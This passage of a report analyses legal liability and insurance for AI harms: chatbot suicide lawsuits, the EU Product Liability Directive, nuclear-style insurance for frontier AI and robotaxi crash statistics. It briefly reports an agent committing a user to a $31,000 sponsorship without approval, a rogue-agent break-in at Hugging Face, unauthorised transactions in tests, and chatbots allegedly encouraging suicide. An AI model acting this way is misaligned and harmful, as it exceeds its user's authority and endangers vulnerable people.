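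The doctrine would also fit *Raine* fairly well. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, and the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases cites that law. If a jury could treat the alleged conversations as a malfunction, the Raines would not first have to prove that a week of testing was too short. The doctrine is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives a lonely teenager gloomy philosophy, because people could reasonably disagree about what a safe answer would have been.

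*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable mistakes, while the traditional categories of tort law all have foreseeability built into them. The paper calls this mismatch the "foreseeability gap" and proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure. This would require developers to prioritise provenance, meaning records of where the parts of a system and its workflow came from.

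In the case of the fire, the question would be why the agent turned on the stove. The developer might have trained it on examples in which "get the kitchen ready" meant turning on the heat at once. Another company's software might have reported the wrong time, or the resident might have changed a setting against the developer's instructions. The case for holding the developer liable is strong in the first situation and much weaker in the others, even if the fire was equally surprising in all three.

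Good records would therefore be valuable to a developer whose system was not at fault. A developer that suspects the way it trained the system was the problem has an incentive not to keep them, unless courts hold missing records against it, as the Missouri court did with the chemical plant in *Elam v. Alcolac*. Records can also show which data and instructions went into a model without explaining why it acted on them as it did.

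Yao puts similar weight on the log of an agent's interactions. He accepts that misalignment may be foreseeable as a class, but he does not think this settles how a court should divide the blame between a developer and a user. In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000. The log could show when the agent went beyond what he had asked for, and whether the agent ever sought his approval.

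Nobody suffered a physical injury in Davos, so Abungu's reform would not apply. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries, but only where the model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. A human assistant who overspends on a client's behalf has not necessarily committed a crime, so the man might have no better claim under that proposal either.

### Missing tests and published findings

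When a developer publishes evidence of a hazard, later injuries of the same kind become more foreseeable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI will find it harder to call that kind of conversation unexpected because it had already published the estimate.

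In the same publication, OpenAI also reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the improvement as evidence of care, but a plaintiff could point to the 9% of conversations in which the updated model did not behave as intended, or ask why the company had not made the improvement earlier.

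In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of the danger from rogue agents. But OpenAI could not have avoided all the allegations by staying silent, because the states also rely on whistleblowers who said it was releasing models without enough safety testing, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests its agents.

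The states' main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Such accusations create a different risk for a company that tests widely but publishes only the good results. A favourable scorecard may help show reasonable care in a negligence case, but a state can call it deceptive if it left out serious problems the company knew about.

The lawsuits so far support the view that missing tests look like carelessness more than the view that publishing hazards is a mistake. The Raines, the families behind the coordination petition and the eight states all complain of too little testing, while the most explicit use of OpenAI's disclosures is in the states' claims about agents. This comparison is only rough evidence of what courts will do, because anyone can allege that a company tested too little, but a plaintiff can quote a damaging report only if the company has published it or a court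 has ordered the company to hand it over. *Garcia* ended before a jury could weigh the defendants' safety work, and OpenAI does not yet know whether its tests will persuade the jury in *Raine*.

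## The European Union's Product Liability Directive and unexpected behaviour

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, will soon be much weaker in the European Union. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is strictly liable for the injuries its defects cause.

A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law. The new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date was 9 December until the European Parliament and Council corrected the text in May 2026. Products on the market before the directive applies stay under the old rules. But a substantial software update, or an AI system's own continued learning, can make an old product legally new, so developers of existing models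 may not stay under the old rules for long.

### What counts as a product and as harm

The Directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, as well as information, such as the contents of an e-book. The exemption for information could lead to disputes over chatbots, in which the developer argues that a harmful answer is only information and the victim argues that the software behind it was defective.

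Only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work.

The directive does not cover financial loss alone, so neither the man whose agent agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship in Davos nor Hugging Face would have a claim under it. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money.

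Where the Directive applies, national law cannot cap the damages and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract. A company can also count as a manufacturer if it builds a product for its own use. A developer that uses an unreleased model in its European offices could therefore be liable if the model injures someone, whereas US products liability does not cover internal use.

### When an AI system is defective

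The victim has to show that the product was defective as well as that they were injured. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, including careless use and use by children, and how other connected products may affect it. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Releasing a better version is not enough to prove that the old one was defective. A developer therefore has less reason to fear that improving its system will be used against it than it would in California, where jurors may hear about later repairs.

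Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. One of the Directive's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, deals with products that can develop "unexpected behaviour". If such behaviour injures someone, the company that designed the product should still be liable, because people can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that it did not expect its model's behaviour.

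Even with this recital, a victim must establish a defect, because recitals guide judges in interpreting a law but do not create liability by themselves. It is also unclear how the recital applies to a model that stops learning when the developer releases it. Many language models keep the same weights between updates and still behave in ways nobody expected. The phrase "unexpected behaviour" is broad enough to cover these models, but the binding article refers only to a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features".

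### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that manufacturers usually know far more than victims about how a product works, and the Directive addresses this imbalance in two ways.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. It can also require the company to organise the evidence and present it in an understandable form.

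American companies are used to such demands, but many European ones are not. According to Reed Smith's briefing *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government accepts that the new duty goes beyond existing Belgian procedure. Advice from in-house lawyers is also not confidential in many member states, so messages like those Meta tried to withhold in Washington might be easier to obtain there.

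Second, the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. Breaking a safety rule can include failing to equip a product with logs that the law requires. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

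A further presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure because the case is technically complex. She then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

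A developer therefore has a reason to make its system easier to understand. If the developer can clearly explain why an agent acted as it did, the victim may have to meet the ordinary standard of proof. But the victim will also have the explanation, so the developer gains only if the explanation is favourable to the developer.

### Defects that nobody could discover

The development-risk defence protects a producer if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, "not … the actual knowledge" of the producer, so a developer that ran no tests is judged by the best tests anyone could have run.

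This removes the advantage a company would gain from ignorance if liability depended only on what it actually knew. The company has no defence if an available test would find the flaw, whether or not it runs the test. If it runs the best available tests and they find nothing, it has good evidence that the flaw was undiscoverable.

The defence is less reassuring when the companies it protects also do much of the research. If every frontier developer neglects to invent a test for some danger, the danger may remain undiscoverable and all of them can use the defence. Publishing test results makes the defence harder to use. OpenAI has reported how often its model makes unauthorised transactions in tests, so a competitor will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered this tendency in its own agent. The competitor might still describe the failure narrowly, as US defendants do, and argue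 that this specific failure was undiscoverable.

A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software within its control, including an update, or by the lack of a necessary safety update that it could have supplied. A manufacturer has control if it can send updates, so a developer that runs an agent on its own servers will rarely be able to use this defence.

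Continued control affects the development-risk defence too. Suppose a developer releases an agent in 2027 and can still fix it in 2028, when researchers discover a danger. The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, so the developer might argue that only what was known in 2027 counts. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control, which favours the victim.

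A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot update the copies other people have downloaded, so it may be able to blame defects on later changes. If it publishes them as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to it. A business that builds those weights into a product it sells would still be liable. These exceptions may encourage research, but they also let a developer reduce its liability by giving up control of its model.

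### One allergic reaction, two developers

Suppose a developer launches a grocery-shopping agent in Germany in January 2027. A customer tells it that she is allergic to peanuts. Her usual sauce is out of stock, so the agent orders a substitute that contains peanuts, and she spends three days in hospital.

If the developer has full records, the court can order it to disclose the log of the customer's order and the results of, say, 20,000 simulated orders. In these simulations, an early version of the agent ignored allergies in one substitution in 200, and an added check reduced this to one in 10,000. The log might clear the developer if it shows that the supermarket's listing left out the peanuts, because the agent may then have been as safe as the public could expect. If the customer ignored a warning from the agent, the court could reduce her damages.

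But the log might show that the agent read the word "peanuts" and ordered the sauce anyway. The test results would then prove that the failure was discoverable, which would defeat the development-risk defence. An error rate of one in 10,000 is also a weak argument against a customer who had stated her allergy, so she would probably win. However, the Directive provides only for compensation and does not add punitive damages, even if the developer knew about the problem.

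A developer with no records can truthfully tell the court that it has nothing to disclose. This does not automatically trigger the presumption of a defect, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, and the Directive does not require it to have run tests. But the customer can still argue for the presumption on the grounds that ordering peanuts for someone with a peanut allergy is an obvious malfunction, or that a defect is likely and too difficult to prove fully. The developer would then have very little evidence to rebut the presumption, and could not easily show that the supermarket was at fault or that the best available tests would have missed the problem.

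If the developer hid records, the court would presume a defect, and the developer might need those records to rebut the presumption.

The table gives rough figures for these outcomes, using made-up chances of winning. It assumes that the untested agent causes 100 such accidents, each worth €40,000 in compensation.

| Developer's position | Accidents | Victims' chance of winning | Expected damages |
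|---|---|---|---|
| No tests or logs | 100 | 90% | €3.6 million |
| Good records, but no fewer accidents | 100 | 60% | €2.4 million |
| Good records, and a repair that halves the accidents | 50 | 60% | €1.2 million |
| Tests find the fault, but the developer leaves it in place | 100 | 100% | €4 million |

Ignoring a bad test result costs the developer only €400,000 more than never testing, because most victims would have won anyway. Testing and repairing the fault saves €2.4 million. Even if the developer thought there was a 50% chance that it would find a fault and leave it in place, testing would reduce its expected damages by €1 million.

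This depends on courts readily applying the presumptions. If only 20% of victims could win against a developer that had no records, and the other figures stayed the same, silence would cost €800,000, making it the cheapest choice in the table.

Test records may also have commercial value before an accident. A supermarket that sells the agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer. The victim can sue either the supermarket or the developer of a defective model inside the agent for the full amount, so the supermarket has good reason to ask for the developer's test results before it buys. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supplier contracts give them access to information they might need in court.

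### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an earlier stage. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. The Swedish government published its bill, *En ny produktansvarslag* (Regeringskansliet, 2026), on 15 October. In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not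 sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

These delays matter because victims generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not put into national law. They have to rely on existing law, though judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The Directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but it lets them depart from the development-risk defence. Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to. Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. An AI developer could therefore use the defence in Germany but not in Finland, even if the same agent caused the same injury in both.

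Finland and Sweden may also make defects easier to prove. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) point out that both countries' proposals drop the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, so a claimant might only need to show that she faces difficulties. The researchers question whether the Directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the dispute over innovation

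In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as a response to victims' difficulty in getting evidence. The AI Liability Directive could have helped some people and companies whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as a business that lost money or a job applicant who suffered discrimination. Without it, they will have to rely on national law.

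The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In its work programme for that year, it wrote that it foresaw no agreement on the text. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new rules. When the Parliament debated AI in October 2026, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari opposed further regulation and argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook.

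Business groups and some politicians have also objected to the cost and fairness of the product rules. Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the upper house's opinion on the German bill, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce criticised the disclosure rules and asked lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness.

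The innovation argument is strongest for small companies, which may be unable to afford a large claim or the insurance against one. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree with that company not to try to recover damages from it later. The development-risk defence also spares companies from paying for defects that nobody could have found. Finland's long exclusion of that defence shows that a country can manage without it, but its market is too small to show how companies would respond if the whole EU did the same.

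Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, answered the innovation argument by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison supports the new product rules better than it supports another law, because from 9 December those rules will treat a dangerous AI agent much like a dangerous charger. But van Sparrentak also wants a liability law to cover the testing and development of AI, which would address incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The AI Act cannot replace such a law, because it allows regulators to fine a developer but does not give the victim a right to compensation.

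## Nuclear power: insurance priced by inspection

The argument that liability discourages innovation is much older than AI. In the 1950s, American utilities hesitated to build nuclear reactors because they feared the claims they could face after a serious accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees some compensation for the public and limits what the industry can owe. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) review how the act works in *The Price-Anderson Act*. They wrote it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

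### Two layers of cover and a cap

The statute, which OpenJurist reprints, requires the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private liability insurance as it can get "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". That is currently $500 million for each site.

If an accident does more damage than this, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally. Under the federal rules (eCFR, *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*), each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, but no more than $24.7 million in any one year, so the full amount could take more than six years to collect. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, 95 reactors take part. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers come to just over $16 billion, which is also the industry's liability cap. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage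 above the cap. Congress has extended the Act to 31 December 2065.

The Act channels claims to the operator, whose insurance policy covers anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. If a supplier's faulty pump caused a leak, victims could collect from the operator's insurance without first working out whether to sue the supplier.

In an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a large release with severe consequences outside the plant, operators and their insurers also waive most of their legal defences. As in the blasting cases, a victim then has to prove only that the release caused her injury.

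The worst US accident was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the first layer at the time of the accident. The NRC decided that the accident was not "extraordinary", so the waiver did not apply.

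### Setting a price without a loss record

Car insurers can estimate next year's claims from millions of past accidents, but nuclear insurers had no such data in 1957 and still have very little. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), in which each member company pays a fixed share of any loss. The pool first offered $60 million of cover, at a time when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

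Arceneaux and colleagues report that ANI's underwriters rely mainly on judgment and consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the price most, so a reactor near a city costs more to insure than an identical one in the countryside. In WTW's interview *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), ANI's Seth Breitmaier explains that even a data centre next door can raise the premium, because an accident could damage it. Much of the price therefore depends on how much harm an accident would do rather than on how well the operator prevents one.

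The operator can influence its operating history. ANI compares each reactor's radiation releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of the other reactors it insures, and lowers or raises the premium accordingly. Its engineers' inspections can also change the premium.

Arceneaux and colleagues do not put a figure on the credits, but the premium limits how large they can be. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A generous 20% credit would save the operator about $220,000 a year, so a $10 million safety upgrade would take about 45 years to pay for itself. Even if the upgrade made the insurance free, it would take about nine. A discount might pay for better monitoring or more training, but not for major engineering work.

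ANI has more power when it decides whether to insure a plant at all, because an operator without cover must find another way to meet the legal requirement. Breitmaier says unaddressed hazards can affect whether a site is insurable.

### Refunds after good years

ANI puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and related expenses. Ten years later it refunds part of the money, and the amount depends on the whole industry's claims. The table shows how much these refunds have varied.

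| Year of premium | Industry premiums | Refund ten years later | Share of premiums returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $20.3 million | $9.1 million | 45% |
| 1989 | $71.1 million | $11.5 million | 16% |
| 1999 | $36.2 million | $22.0 million | 61% |
| 2008 | $76.0 million | $53.2 million | 70% |

The plan is a practical answer to ambiguity loading. Insurers charge for losses far worse than any they have seen, and return much of the money if those losses do not happen. They keep the investment income on the reserve, which makes up about half of what they earn from the business. In 2017 the industry paid $112.6 million in premiums under the plan. Four years of premiums at that rate would have covered a total loss of the $450 million then insured at one site. No US accident has used up the first layer.

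The refund gives an individual plant little reason to improve, because careful and careless operators get back the same percentage. It is also a poor measure of safety, because some of the improvement in refunds may come from changes in the law. Lawsuits and legal costs increased after Three Mile Island and a large jury award over plutonium contamination in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, but courts later required plaintiffs to show actual injury or damage.

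### Insurers, the regulator and the industry's own inspectors

ANI's engineers inspect groundwater monitoring, fire protection, waste handling, worker training and emergency plans, among other things. Breitmaier says they aim to make a claim less likely and to make sure ANI can defend against one.

The second aim makes monitoring records valuable. Most claims come from workers or neighbours who blame an illness on ordinary operations, and some allege exposure as far back as the 1960s. Good records can show that a plant released too little radiation to explain the illness, though they could also help the plaintiff. A chemical manufacturer facing similar claims might prefer not to monitor, but a reactor operator's regulator and insurer both check its monitoring.

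American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says the insurers' inspections supplement those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice among its members. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) illustrates INPO's influence with a case in which its warnings about a utility went unheeded. INPO sent the warnings to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

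Operators have a strong financial reason to watch one another. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage. Insurers would pay $500 million, and operators would owe $100 million for each of their 95 reactors. If a company with two reactors makes a repair that lowers the annual chance of this accident at its plant by one in 10,000, it prevents $1 million of expected damage a year. The company saves $20,000 of that in liability, the insurers save $50,000 and the other operators save $930,000. The other operators therefore have far more liability at stake than the insurers do. The company also has reasons beyond liability to make the repair, since an accident could cost it the plant.

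Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a separate mutual insurer owned by the utilities, strengthens this peer pressure. It covers damage to the plants and requires its members to belong to INPO. The rating agency AM Best notes that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so.

The NRC decides whether a plant may operate. In 2019 its inspectors documented 422 problems, and it judged more than 99% of them to be of very low significance. It also tracks events that could have contributed to reactor core damage. Over the ten years to 2020, such events declined in six of its eight categories and stayed flat in two. The figures suggest that plants became safer, but the NRC was partly assessing its own oversight, and the trend does not show how much insurers contributed.

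Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, traces the history of the Act and its renewals to examine how nuclear insurance affects safety. Such a history can show what insurers did, but it cannot easily separate their effect on safety from that of the NRC and INPO. ANI, the NRC and INPO all inspect the same plants, and ANI uses the NRC's and INPO's findings when it judges whether a new operator is ready.

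Premiums also changed little after major accidents, so they probably did not do much to improve safety. They rose only modestly after Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima meltdowns in Japan in 2011, one company left the pool, but premiums did not change.

Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules to encourage new reactors. If the NRC inspects less and ANI's standards stay the same, researchers may have a better test of how much the insurers achieve alone.

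### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics regard the cap as a hidden subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear any damage above it. Firey (2026), in *Trump Sweetens the Nuclear Energy Pot, But Will Anyone Play?*, counts the Act among the government's breaks for nuclear power.

Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident with damage far above the cap, which nobody knows. If such an accident would leave $100 billion unpaid, the subsidy per reactor is $100,000 a year if the annual probability is one in a million, and $1 million if it is one in 100,000.

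The cap could also make operators less careful. Once damage reaches $16 billion, an operator's liability gives it no reason to stop the accident from getting worse. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits compensation but not the harm.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what any company pays. A legal cap well above what the company could afford, combined with compulsory insurance, therefore leaves victims better off. This is a good defence of the $16 billion total but a weaker one of how the Act divides it, because the operator responsible for the accident owes at most about $166 million per reactor in the second layer, surcharge included, even if it could pay much more.

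Insurers defend the cap and channelling on different grounds. They argue that without them, every supplier would want its own policy. One accident could then trigger dozens of policies at once, so insurers would offer less cover on each. This argument is stronger for channelling than for the cap, because an insurer can limit its own policy to $500 million whether or not the law caps the operator's total liability. Private insurers also provide only about 3% of the $16 billion.

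Investors care about channelling too. Japan has agreed to help fund a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that the project's lenders fear they could be liable for a meltdown. American officials have assured them that they would not be, but only verbally.

### Applying the model to frontier AI

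Cristian Trout would apply much of this system to frontier AI developers. They would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in the nuclear system, nobody else would be liable, the law would cap total liability, and developers would have to buy insurance. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

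He has two main reasons for making insurance compulsory. First, developers would be judgment-proof in a catastrophe. Second, the developers that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for the risk before anything went wrong.

Trout expects insurers to model how accidents happen, inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. The nuclear record is good evidence for the prediction about inspections. It is weaker evidence for precise pricing, since ANI still relies mostly on judgment after nearly 70 years. But ANI's history shows that insurers can cover a new technology before they have a loss record.

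Reactors are easier to inspect than AI models, partly because their physics is well understood. Engineers can trace how a failed pump and a failed backup might lead to a meltdown. AI researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they have no comparable account of how it would cause a catastrophe. Even for reactors, risk is hard to estimate. When operators studied their plants in the 1990s, their estimates of the chance of core damage from earthquakes, fires and other outside events differed by several orders of magnitude, partly because they used different methods.

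A reactor also stays in one place and keeps much the same design for decades. ANI can take months to review a complicated site, and an AI developer might release a new model before such a review was finished. An insurer could instead inspect what changes more slowly, such as how the developer isolates its test environments, limits its agents' permissions and responds to incidents. ANI already does this to some extent, because its engineers concentrate on monitoring and emergency programmes.

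Shared failures are a harder problem. A meltdown at one plant does not cause meltdowns at the others, so the operators of 94 undamaged reactors can help pay for it. A fault in a popular AI model could harm people in millions of places on the same day, and other developers' models might have the same weakness if they were trained in similar ways. There are also far fewer AI developers to share the bill. If five developers had to fund a $15 billion second layer, each would owe $3 billion, about 19 times what an operator owes for one reactor.

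The law would also need to define an insurable AI accident, and Tran expects disputes over the definition. Radiation can be measured at the plant's fence, but a cyberattack may be hard to trace to a particular model. Trout's definition includes near misses, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in at Hugging Face "easily could have" been a catastrophe.

Kierans and colleagues also recommend learning from nuclear power, which they consider the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they study. They suggest that a liability cap could encourage developers to adopt rigorous safety standards and document their work. Under Price-Anderson, however, a poorly rated plant that keeps its licence has the same cap as an excellent one. A cap for AI developers would reward good alignment evidence only if its terms depended on that evidence.

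*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that the right kind of insurer is unlikely to emerge without government action. It recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, which would encourage a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL. In a mutual, each developer would have a financial reason to inspect its rivals' safety work, but would also have to let them inspect its own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though a mutual owned by the developers could also compete with his employer.

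## Self-driving cars: crash records that insurers can price

Unlike nuclear insurers, car insurers have plenty of claims to learn from, and they can calculate how many claims a group of drivers produces per mile. They can calculate the same rate for self-driving cars, so a company that makes its cars safer can show it in figures insurers already use.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs robotaxis in several US cities. These cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

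### Claims and crashes per mile

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. People make a liability claim when they blame the insured driver for an injury or damage, so claims reflect an insurer's costs better than a count of crashes does. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and adjusted the human baseline to the zip codes where the cars drove.

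The later study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars produced 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Against recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

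These percentages are based on Waymo's nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from average human drivers. With so few claims, a standard 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims runs from about 72% to 99%. Even 72% would be a large improvement, but an insurer that set premiums for a 92% reduction when the true figure was 72% would collect less than a third of what it needed. Waymo also co-wrote the study and had a commercial interest in the result.

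Waymo has since published crash data for 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026. The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

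The last row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo could not have made this comparison a few years ago. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company acknowledged that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about severe collisions. At the human rate in the table, that distance would produce only one or two serious-injury crashes on average.

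The human figures need adjusting too, because people do not report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, did its own comparison, removing duplicate reports and counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo's own data for San Francisco shows 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different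 periods and kinds of crash, so both figures could be right, but an insurer would set very different prices depending on which one it used.

Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently. Repairs can be costly because even a minor bump can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors.

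Juries may also award more against a technology company than against an ordinary driver, and a very large jury award is called a "nuclear verdict". An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in US courts. For example, two injury claims against robotaxis averaging $650,000 would cost as much in total as 26 claims against human drivers averaging $50,000.

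When a customer's record is short, insurers often combine it with the record of a larger group, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. Suppose claims cost 10 cents a mile for human drivers and 1 cent a mile for a robotaxi company. An insurer that gives the company's record a weight of 80% would expect claims of 2.8 cents a mile. If the company then expands to a snowy city and the insurer reduces the weight to 30%, the expected claims rise to 7.3 cents a mile. The company could lower that figure by driving safely in the snow for long enough, even if its cars did not improve.

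### Half price under Tesla's software

Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the insurer Lemonade launched a policy in Arizona that charges Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on. FSD can steer, brake and change lanes, but a human driver has to supervise it.

With the owner's permission, Lemonade receives data directly from Tesla, so it knows which miles the software drove without relying on the customer's word. According to Claims Journal (2026), Lemonade also uses the data to predict the risk of each software version and expects to cut prices further as Tesla releases safer versions. A software improvement could therefore make the car cheaper to insure within months.

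Lemonade bases the discount on Tesla's own crash data. It says the data shows that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones and so should cost half as much. Tesla reports 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 63% fewer off the highway and 14% fewer on it. If those figures are right, a commuter who uses FSD only on highways gets 50% off for a 14% reduction in crash risk.

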